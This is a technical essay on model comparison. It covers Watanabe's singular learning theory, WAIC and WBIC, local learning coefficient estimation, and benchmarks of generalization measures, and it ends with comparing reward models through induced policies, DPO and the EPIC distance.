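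In a regular model, a prior can change the leading term only if its density is zero or infinite at the one true parameter setting, which would be unlikely. In singular models, common priors can change it. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives the example of mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of several groups. The usual prior on the groups' shares is the Dirichlet distribution, and changing its adjustable setting can change λ. Jeffreys' prior is zero at the singularities and raises λ to at least half the parameter count, so the prior that behaves most like normalised maximum likelihood in regular models removes the reduced complexity penalty in singular ones.

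### Watanabe's general formula

Watanabe calls minus the log evidence the free energy, a term from physics. His formula for it is

free energy = nLₙ(θ\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n,

where θ\* is any of the best settings and Lₙ is the average log loss on the n training observations. In a regular model with k parameters, λ = k/2 and m = 1, which gives BIC's penalty.

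The example was easy because K was already a product of powers. For other models, Watanabe uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which guarantees a change of variables that turns K, near any of its zeros, into a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯. The prior, multiplied by the stretching factor from the change of variables, becomes a product of powers |u₁|^(h₁) |u₂|^(h₂) ⋯, apart from a positive factor. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of variables that attain it. In abx, both k's are 1. The uniform prior has h = 0 for both variables, so λ = ½, and the prior proportional to |ab| has h = 1 for both, so λ = 1. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a three-parameter network that does need a change of variables. Its λ is ¾, half the value that BIC assumes.

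When the best settings differ in how degenerate they are, the most degenerate ones determine the result. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) shows that a region's coefficient is the smallest coefficient at any of its points. In abx, λ is ½ along both arms of the cross, and the log log n discount comes from the point where they meet.

The coefficient λ also depends on the true distribution. If the hidden unit squares its input, so that the output is b(ax)², Graziani finds that λ is ¼ when the true output is zero and ½ otherwise. Someone who does not know whether the true output is zero therefore does not know how large a complexity penalty to apply. Even when the true distribution is known, λ is hard to compute. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an exact algorithm for models with two parameters, and use it to show that adding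 layers that share weights can lower the coefficient.

### WAIC and WBIC

Watanabe devised two criteria that do not require anyone to know λ. Both need many parameter settings sampled from the posterior.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the log loss on new data of a forecaster who averages the model's predictions over the posterior. It adds a correction to that forecaster's average log loss on the training data. The correction is the variance of each observation's log-probability across parameter settings sampled from the posterior, averaged over the observations. A high variance means the data leave the prediction for that observation uncertain. In a regular model that contains the truth, the variances add up to about k, which is AIC's correction. In a singular model their sum can differ from k, but WAIC's average is still right to leading order.

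Watanabe points out that the forecaster's excess loss on new data and WAIC's estimate of it add up to roughly 2λ/n in every sample. Each averages λ/n, so when the excess loss is above average, WAIC's estimate tends to be below average. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same defect.

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy by averaging the total training log loss, nLₙ, over a tempered posterior, in which every likelihood is raised to the power β = 1/log n. With a million observations, β is 0.072, so each observation has about 7% of its normal weight. The estimate works because the tempered evidence shrinks roughly like (βn)^(−λ), so the derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to β is λ/β. This derivative is also the average excess loss under the tempered posterior, and it equals λ log n when β is 1/log n.

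For abx with a uniform prior and a million observations, WBIC gives a penalty of about 5.80 nats and BIC gives 13.82, while the correct value is 4.66. Most of WBIC's error comes from the log log n term, which it is not designed to reproduce exactly.

WAIC and WBIC differ in the same way as AIC and BIC. WAIC is used to minimise the loss on new data and WBIC to minimise the free energy, and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) describes these aims as incompatible. The two criteria also need separate sampling runs, because WAIC uses the ordinary posterior and WBIC does not. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derive a way to estimate WAIC from WBIC's samples. On the scale of the total log loss, however, the error in their formula can grow like √(log n), while WAIC's correction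 stays constant. The estimate could therefore be too rough to distinguish models with similar WAIC values.

Both criteria assume independent observations, but successive words in a document are not independent. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending the theory to dependent observations as an open problem. Watanabe's proofs also require a bounded set of parameters and a loss that equals its power series near every point, and ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy the second requirement. A further condition limits how much the log-likelihood ratio can vary for parameter settings near the best one. It holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, but can fail if the model is both singular and wrong, as a language model almost certainly is.

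### Comparing two trained networks

Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a large network, but researchers can explore the neighbourhood of one trained setting. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of λ for such a neighbourhood. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the trained setting's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, so describing a good one takes less precision.

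The estimate uses the same principle as WBIC. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the version for transformers, the usual design of language models:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained setting).

The samples come from a tempered posterior with an extra penalty on distance from the trained parameters, which keeps the samples nearby. Researchers usually draw them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training but adds random noise at every step. If small random movements raise the loss a lot, the estimate is high.

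Suppose network A's training loss is 0.0005 nats per observation lower than network B's, but its local coefficient is 50 higher. Ignoring smaller terms, with a million observations A's better fit adds 500 nats to its log evidence relative to B's, and its extra complexity subtracts 50 × ln 1,000,000, or 691 nats, so the region around B has more evidence. With two million observations, the fit adds 1,000 nats and the complexity subtracts 725, so the region around A has more. A Bayesian posterior would therefore move from B's region to A's as the amount of data grew.

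The local coefficient compares regions and does not measure how well any particular network will predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, reports that the coefficient can still reveal differences between models with similar training losses. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that researchers can directly compare networks trained with different settings if they estimate every coefficient on one fixed loss.

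### How reliable the estimates are

The most direct test uses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear activations, because their coefficients can be calculated exactly. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five sampling methods on such networks, with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Every method could get the average right at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, a significant fraction of its runs failed numerically. Two methods that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range and more often put networks in the right order.

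The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD gave values that were too low at the most degenerate settings and accurate at typical ones. The adaptive methods gave values that were too high at typical settings. The same method could therefore rank two solutions in the wrong order if they differed in degeneracy.

Less evidence exists for language models, because nobody knows their true coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured individual attention heads (the parts that move information between words) in a four-layer model and could check only whether the estimates were stable. An adaptive method with RMSProp scaling gave consistent results throughout training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the adaptive method failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite earlier uses on language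 models with up to 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used such estimates to follow how the heads of a two-layer model took on different roles. The method therefore looks useful for tracking changes within one model, but these results don't show that the absolute values are right.

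SGLD's settings take work to choose. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), step sizes ranged from 0.003 to 0.00001 across five experiments. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a large nβ reduces bias but makes the samples move too little, while a small nβ may let them drift to a different solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge, and proposes a more direct estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples. Existing convergence proofs don't help, because they assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate those limits.

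### Unfinished training and finite data

The usual estimate of the local learning coefficient assumes that the trained parameters are at a local minimum of the loss, but training often stops before reaching one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, applied this estimate to five small networks throughout their training on handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the estimate averaged −3,161, although a true coefficient cannot be negative. This happened because the sampler found parameters with a lower loss than its starting point. Between the 40th and 100th passes, the estimate rose from 253 to 373. When Cai instead measured the loss from the lowest point on the sampler's path, the estimate fell from 117 to 91, so the choice of reference point determined whether the networks appeared to become more or less complex.

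Cai also tested a version that uses the variance of the loss, which needs no baseline. Random differences between batches of data accounted for 78% of the raw variance at the 40th pass, and removing their contribution reversed the apparent trend late in training.

A more basic objection is that ordinary training does not sample from a posterior. It starts from a random setting of the parameters, follows the gradient and stops when the training budget runs out, so it may never reach the region with the most evidence. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (Ohzeki, 2026) proposes replacing the posterior with the distribution of settings that a training procedure reaches in a given time. Under suitable smoothness assumptions, this distribution has its own learning coefficient and its own WBIC. The criterion then ranks combinations of model and training procedure, which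 is closer to what engineers choose between. Ohzeki treats the step from training to such a distribution as a modelling assumption, not a theorem about every algorithm, and reports no experiments.

Even with perfect sampling, asymptotic formulas can be inaccurate for finite data. For abx with a uniform prior, the exact value of the local estimate is close to ½ − 1/(ln(nβ) + 1.27), so nβ would have to be about 10⁴³ to bring it within 0.01 of the true coefficient, ½. Cai simulated the same cross-shaped geometry with nβ = 10,000 and got 0.43. An exact calculation for those settings gives 0.42, so most of the gap from ½ came from slow convergence to the asymptotic value, not from the sampler. The lower number is still useful because it approximates how fast the charge is growing at that scale.

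The remainder in Watanabe's formula is harder to dismiss because it can be large when there are many parameters, even though it stays bounded as n grows. In a network with a million parameters, a remainder of a tenth of a nat per parameter adds up to 100,000 nats, far more than the differences in the example of networks A and B. Much of it may cancel when we compare two networks with the same design and prior, but the theory does not guarantee that.

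## Do the criteria pick the better network in experiments?

The theory doesn't settle how well these formulas work for networks of realistic size, so researchers have trained thousands of networks and checked the formulas' rankings. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test, which used nearly 13,000 image classifiers of three designs, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random seed and a few other settings.

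They computed 40 measures for each network from clean photographs. They then tested the networks on clean test photographs, on corrupted ones (with added noise, for example) and on sequences of slightly perturbed ones. A useful measure should be higher for networks whose accuracy drops more from training to test photographs. To score a measure, they took pairs of networks that differ in one setting and subtracted the share of pairs the measure orders wrongly from the share it orders correctly. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score of 0.2 means the measure orders 60% of pairs correctly if there are no ties.

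They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups. The regret of a pick is 0 if that network had the smallest drop in accuracy on the altered photographs and 1 if it had the largest.

| Measure | Score, clean | Score, corrupted | Score, perturbed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance from starting weights | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.132 |
| TIC's correction | −0.008 | 0.156 | 0.229 | 0.175 |
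| WAIC's correction | −0.083 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| AIC's penalty | −0.017 | −0.060 | −0.071 | 0.351 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean photographs | | | | 0.178 |
| Log loss on held-out clean photographs | | | | 0.435 |
| Random choice | | | | 0.394 |

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights. It does best here, but its score of 0.292 still means it gets about a third of the pairs wrong.

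TIC is derived for new data from the same source as the training data. The clean test photographs are that kind of data, and TIC's score on them is almost exactly zero. That score is an average that combines 0.32 when only the learning rate changes with −0.23 when only the weight decay changes. TIC does better on altered photographs, which its derivation doesn't cover, so it may be measuring a general sensitivity to small changes, much as sharpness does. The experiment was also not quite a fair test of the theory, because Nakai and colleagues measured drops in accuracy instead of log loss, used only the diagonals of TIC's two matrices, and replaced WAIC's posterior samples with dropout or random noise in the weights.

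Choosing the network with the smallest drop in accuracy can select a bad network, because one that guesses at random has no drop. Nakai and colleagues mostly avoided this by keeping only networks with a training log loss of at most 0.01 nats. A misclassified photograph has a log loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so these networks misclassify at most 1.4% of the training photographs, and the drop is nearly the same as the error rate on the altered photographs. Without that filter, the regret of held-out accuracy rises to 0.300 and TIC's falls to 0.144, but some of the networks that then count in TIC's favor may simply have learned less.

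With the filter, TIC and held-out accuracy are practically tied. Held-out log loss does worse than random choice, probably because of overconfidence, so the result is weaker evidence against the third view than it appears. Suppose network A labels 92% of photographs correctly and is always 99.9% confident, while network B labels 90% correctly and is always 95% confident. If each spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, their log losses are 0.73 and 0.57 nats, so B ranks first. Reducing each network's confidence to match its accuracy changes none of its labels, but the losses become 0.45 and 0.54, so A ranks first. Engineers who need only the labels should therefore compare accuracy, or adjust the confidence before comparing log loss. Those who will use the probabilities without adjusting them should choose B.

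### Counting parameters after the fit is perfect

AIC's poor result is unsurprising, because in two of the three designs every network had the same number of parameters, so AIC's penalty could not rank them. Parameter count can also be misleading when it does vary. The best-known example is double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described and named in 2019. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the model can just fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again.

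Linear regression is enough to produce this. Suppose we have 100 observations and 200 independent, normally distributed features. Ten features account for half of the signal, and the other 190 contribute equally to the rest. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.02. When a model uses more than 100 features, many settings of its weights fit the data perfectly. We choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. A standard formula then gives the expected errors.

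| Features used, starting with the strongest | Expected squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 3.40 |
| 110 | 3.18 |
| 150 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.54 |

The last three models all have a training error of zero, so any criterion that adds a fixed penalty per parameter ranks the model with 110 features first and the one with 200 last, which is the reverse of the correct order. AIC and BIC both make this mistake, though BIC's penalty is larger. A modest held-out sample would usually rank the models correctly, because their test errors differ so much.

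The extra features help because they let the model fit the data with smaller weights, which no parameter count can measure. Other corrections might capture this effect. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, cite Okuno and Yano (2023), who showed that the variance WAIC uses as its correction still describes the gap between training and test loss in models with more parameters than observations. Okuno and Yano estimate this variance with Langevin sampling, which needs only first derivatives of the loss. The cruder WAIC in the 2026 benchmark scored below zero on clean photographs, so the quality of the sampling may matter a great deal.

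### Why other tests of TIC look better

*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) seems to be the first paper to test TIC on neural networks. It kept only the large eigenvalues of each network's curvature matrix, because the full matrix has no usable inverse. According to Naganuma and colleagues, the networks in the paper had two layers and at most a few hundred parameters.

Naganuma and colleagues tested over 5,000 networks of 12 designs. They compared an estimate of TIC's correction with the gap between training and test log loss. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73 for VGG-16, their largest design at about 134 million parameters, and 0.77 for the smaller ResNet-8. For a three-layer network on shrunken images of digits, the correlation was −0.44.

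They attribute the difference to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output is close to a linear function of them. Training then has a single solution, as TIC's derivation requires. They also argue that the Fisher matrix becomes invertible because it has the same eigenvalues as the kernel, but only the non-zero eigenvalues are the same. VGG-16 had about 3,360 parameters per training image and ten outputs, so at least 99.7% of the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix on the training images must be zero.

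An exact calculation for ResNet-8 would need more than 200 terabytes of memory, so the large experiments report correlations for the trace of I divided by the trace of J, which requires no matrix inversion. Here I is the variance of the slope of the log-probability, and J is the log-probability's average curvature. The ratio is a lower bound on a simplified TIC and can be a very loose one. If the model is correct, I equals J and the ratio is 1 however many parameters the model has, while TIC's correction equals the number of parameters. The experiments therefore show that a ratio of gradient noise to curvature can follow the gap, but they don't confirm Takeuchi's formula.

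The choice of comparisons probably explains part of why the correlation is 0.77 in one study and about zero in another. Naganuma and colleagues pooled networks with very different settings, including learning rates from a millionth to ten for ResNet-8. A network trained at a millionth would hardly learn anything, so it would have almost no gap and be easy to rank. The 2026 benchmark compares networks that differ in one setting, which is harder and closer to the choices engineers face.

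Naganuma and colleagues also used validation data to estimate the correction. Anyone who has such data can measure the gap directly by subtracting the training loss from the validation loss, so the best argument for TIC is that it might be less noisy. They tested this in a single experiment, using TIC to decide which ResNet-8 training runs to stop early. The result was encouraging, since TIC kept the run that would have finished best, while validation loss kept the one that would have finished third.

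### Measures that change when the predictions don't

This line of testing began with *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained convolutional networks. Some measures failed surprisingly, but others, including several based on sharpness, looked promising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argued, however, that good averages can hide consistent failures. It evaluated the rankings of 24 measures 1.6 million times and reported that every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

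In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, a measure of size built from the products of weights along each route through the network. With small training sets and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 100,000 under one common optimiser and around 0.1 under another, but the test error barely differed. They also proved that, for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, two training schedules can give the same predictions at every step while the weights in one grow far larger.

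Held-out log loss can't fail in this way, because it depends only on the probabilities a network assigns. If two networks always assign the same probabilities, D(truth || model) is the same for both, even if their weights differ.

Relative entropy between distributions over weights doesn't have this protection. It appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which guarantee with high probability that the test error of a randomised network is at most

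training error + √( (D(posterior || prior) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 50,000 observations, δ = 0.05 and a relative entropy of 5,000 nats, the added term is 0.22, so a network with no training errors has a guaranteed error rate of at most 22%.

Zhang and Louis tested a well-regarded measure of this kind on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The measure gave nearly the same values for all three, although the real error rates were far apart. They also examined some of the tightest known bounds, which are computed after compressing the network. The relative entropy in these bounds hardly changed as the training set grew, and most of the bound came from the compressed network's errors on its training data. A bound can therefore be close to the real error rate without explaining why one network predicts better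 than another.

### Evidence and code length

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests is a form of evidence, which uses the probability that a network with random weights would label the whole training set correctly. A bound based on this probability put the three collections in the right order of difficulty and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. But the bound is the same for every network of one design trained on the same data, whatever the optimiser or learning rate, so it can help with choosing a design but not with choosing among five finished networks of that design. The calculation also approximates the network by a Gaussian process, which leaves out any features the network learns in training.

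Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that evidence can lead to the wrong choice even between designs, because it counts a model's poor early predictions. They proposed conditioning on part of the data and counting only the predictions for the rest, which brings evidence closer to a held-out score.

Code length has the same drawback. In 2018 Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed that prequential codes for image labels were much shorter than codes based on a popular approximation to the posterior, so deep networks could compress their data well despite their many parameters. For language models that see each text only once, finding the prequential code length now takes almost no extra computation. Each batch of text is new when the model is scored on it, so the code length is the sum of the training losses.

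Suppose model A averages 2.60 nats per token over a billion training tokens and ends at 2.30, while model B averages 2.65 and ends at 2.25. A's code for the training data is 50 million nats shorter. If both models stop training at that point, B makes up the difference over the next billion tokens and stays ahead after that. Someone deploying a finished model should choose B, which would have the lower held-out log loss.

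*Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that, if the model class contains the true distribution, there is a two-part code whose excess length grows with sample size in the same way as the complexity term in Watanabe's free energy. The code assigns short codewords to distributions that many parameter settings closely approximate.

The accompanying experiments used models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At many points in training, the experimenters rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats per token. Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed to keep the loss increase within this limit rose almost linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient (R² = 0.98).

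This is good evidence that the coefficient measures something real in large models. It is weaker evidence for the theory, which predicts a straight line only for very small rises in loss, and for the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of levels). A rise of 0.5 nats is large, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 39%. The experiments also didn't test whether the coefficient picks the better model. In these runs it rose as training went on, so the model with the lowest coefficient would generally be one that had barely trained. When the coefficient is combined with the loss, as in the free energy, the loss usually determines the ranking at this scale. With 300 billion tokens, an improvement of 0.001 nats per token outweighs any increase in the coefficient below about 11 million.

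### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Two networks with the same held-out loss can still behave differently on other inputs. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020. They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the networks did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests.

Suppose two networks are trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which the cows always stand on grass and the camels on sand. Network S classifies by the animal's shape and network B by the background. Suppose also that 5% of the photographs are mislabelled, so each cue matches the label 95% of the time, and that each network gives 95% probability to the animal its cue indicates. Both networks then give the same probabilities for every photograph and have a log loss of 0.199 nats, so no test set of any size from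 this source can distinguish them. If each animal then appears on grass and sand equally often, S still has a loss of 0.199, but B's rises to 1.52.

For a classifier, the relative entropy we estimate from held-out data is an average over inputs:

D(truth || model) = Σ p(x) D( truth(· | x) || model(· | x) ),

where p(x) is how often input x occurs in the test distribution. An input that never occurs there has a weight of zero, so the network's answer to it has no effect on the ranking. Rare inputs have almost as little effect. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, B's average loss is only 0.00027 nats higher than S's. A test set of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no such photograph at all.

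The 2026 benchmark shows something similar with real networks. On the mildest corruptions, choosing by held-out accuracy on clean photographs gave an average regret of 0.13, against 0.34 for random choice. On the harshest, the figures were 0.37 and 0.51. Held-out accuracy therefore still beat random choice, but it was much less useful when the photographs looked unlike those used to measure it. TIC's regret rose only from 0.14 to 0.21. Each comparison uses four or five groups of networks, so Nakai and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. The best measures also varied with the design of the network.

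Measures of a network's internal complexity might help choose between networks when test loss can't, because a network that has memorised its data and one that has found a general rule may have different coefficients even if their losses are equal. But the simpler network isn't always better, and a preference for simplicity could well favour B, because the background is probably an easier cue to learn than the shape of a cow.

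Engineers can find out whether two networks differ by running both on unlabelled inputs from the setting where they plan to use them. A single picture of a cow on a beach would reveal the disagreement between S and B, but engineers would still need a label for that picture to decide which network is right.

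## What relative entropy between reward models measures

We can compare reward models by relative entropy only through the probabilities that their scores imply, either for people's choices or for the responses themselves. This is because nobody can say what the correct score for a chatbot's response is, whereas a photograph of a cow has a correct label.

### Predicting people's choices

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a model of human choice that economists also use. In this model, a person judges each response by a fixed reward plus random noise and picks the one with the higher total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly.

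Each comparison then has two possible outcomes, like a coin flip. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, write the standard training loss as an average over the true distribution of human choices. It splits up in the same way as the coin's log loss:

long-run log loss = H(choices) + average of D(people's choice || model's prediction),

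where the average is over the prompts and pairs of responses that engineers sample. Since H(choices) is the same for every reward model, log loss ranks reward models just as it ranks other classifiers.

H(choices) can be large because people disagree. Long Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair were equally hard to judge, that would mean about 83% of labellers favour the more popular response, and H(choices), which is the log loss of a perfect reward model, would be 0.453 nats.

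The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Relative entropy is lowest when the reward model gives all three the same score, and even then it is 0.057 nats.

The predicted choices depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change the choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty either. So if the best answer to one prompt scores 5 and the best answer to another scores 1, that doesn't mean the first answer is better. Zeng and colleagues note that setting the score of one reference response determines the constant.

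The size of the differences within a prompt does matter. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the correct difference is 1. A reward model that puts A ahead by 2.5 has a relative entropy of 0.169 nats, while one that gives both responses the same score has 0.111. Log loss therefore ranks the model with no preference above the one that favors the response most people prefer. Engineers who plan to correct the scale anyway by adjusting the KL penalty should rescale the rewards before comparing log losses, as with overconfident image classifiers.

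The ranking also depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, each have a true reward of zero. Reward model X scores A 1 point too high, and reward model Y scores B 1 point too high. Each model has an error of 0.120 nats on every pair that includes the response it overrates. If all three pairs are equally common, both models average 0.080 nats and tie.

Engineers usually draw the pairs from a language model, though. If it produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the engineers discard pairs of identical responses, A appears in 89% of the remaining pairs and B in 33%. X then averages 0.107 nats and Y 0.040, so Y ranks higher only because its mistake is about a rarer response.

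### The policy that a reward model induces

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = average reward under π − β D(π || π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy. For a single prompt, we can write both terms as one sum over the possible responses y:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. If we call their total Z and divide by it, we get a proper distribution, the induced policy:

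π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting it into the sum gives

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π || π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the relative entropy is zero only when π equals π_r, so the induced policy is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps, with whole sequences of states in place of single responses.

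This equation also gives the loss from training on a flawed reward model. If training reaches the policy that the flawed model induces, that policy's true reward minus the same penalty falls short of the optimum by exactly β D(flawed || true), where both arguments are induced policies. The opposite order, D(true || flawed), is the flawed policy's extra log loss on responses drawn from the policy induced by the true reward.

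We can also work backwards from a policy to a reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r gives

r(y) = β log( π_r(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

We don't need to compute Z, because it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Any language model therefore defines a reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but only once we choose β and a reference policy to divide by. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to develop Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. In their test on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

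### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for the induced policy looks like Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference policy as a prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the induced policy as the posterior.

This works best when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a reader finds the response inoffensive, which is 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. With β = 1, the prior of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.435, 0.130 and 0.435, the probability of each response given that a reader found it inoffensive. The evidence counts 1/β times, so β = ½ gives 0.282, 0.153 and 0.565, as if two readers had independently found the response inoffensive.

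The derivation requires rewards that are never above zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. We can meet this condition by subtracting the highest reward from every reward, which doesn't change the policy. It is harder to say what the evidence is when the scores come from human comparisons. With β = 1, the induced policy's odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that a person would choose one over the other. If the reference policy favours A over B by 6 to 1 and A scores 1 point higher, the induced policy favours A by 16.3 to 1. The odds of human choice play the role of a Bayes factor, but nobody has observed an event that would make them one, so calling the induced policy a "posterior" is more of an analogy here.

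Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect and many other responses are nearly as good. They also note that training methods which minimise D(target || policy) give comparable results, although these methods are no longer equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the usual method works because it moves the policy towards a target distribution, but admit that their account offers little help with choosing settings such as β.

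Real training may also stop well short of the induced policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance from the reference. In that case, relative entropy between induced policies only roughly describes the trained models.

### How the reference policy and β change the ranking

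We can now compare X and Y by their induced policies. Because the true reward is zero everywhere, the true induced policy is just the reference policy. Suppose the reference probabilities are again 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and β = 1. Under X, A's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.6e, or 1.631, and Z is 2.031. The induced policy is 0.803, 0.049 and 0.148, and

D(true || X) = ln 2.031 − 0.6 = 0.109.

For Y, Z is 1.172, and D(true || Y) is ln 1.172 − 0.1, or 0.059. The table also shows the results of swapping the first two reference probabilities and of using a smaller β.

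| Reference policy (A, B, C) | β | D(true \|\| X) | D(true \|\| Y) | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.059 | Y |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.109 | X |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.494 | 2.256 | X |

The reward models are the same in every row. With β = 1, an error about a common response matters more because it shifts more probability. With β = 0.2, each policy puts nearly all its probability on the response its reward model overrates. X's policy produces A 99.6% of the time instead of the correct 60%, which is a smaller error than that of Y's policy, which produces B 94% of the time instead of 10%. The earlier comparison data still favour Y, so the two ways of getting a distribution rank the reward models differently.

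The reverse order gives the loss in penalised reward. In the first row it is 0.095 for X and 0.073 for Y. All of this loss comes from drifting away from the reference policy, since the three responses are equally good. Neither error matters to engineers who don't care about drift for its own sake.

Nobody can compute the relative entropy between real language models exactly, because that requires a sum over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that people usually estimate it by drawing responses from one model and averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. These estimates are noisy and can even be negative. In the first row of the table, a single response drawn from the true policy gives an estimate for X of −0.29 if the response is A and 0.71 otherwise, so the estimate is negative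 60% of the time. We would need about 720 responses for the gap between X and Y to reach twice its standard error.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the relative entropy between the two models' next-token distributions exactly at each step, which is possible because the list of tokens is finite. They prove that this estimate is still correct on average and never has higher variance. It was also more stable when they compared a small language model before and after training it to write positive film reviews.

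### Comparing rewards without an induced policy

Researchers have also tried to measure the distance between rewards directly, usually for agents that move between states by taking actions and receive a reward for each transition. Some changes to a reward never affect which policy is best. Two such changes are multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. For a chatbot that gives one response and then stops, shaping amounts to adding a constant for each prompt.

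In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores these changes. It converts both rewards to a standard form without shaping, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

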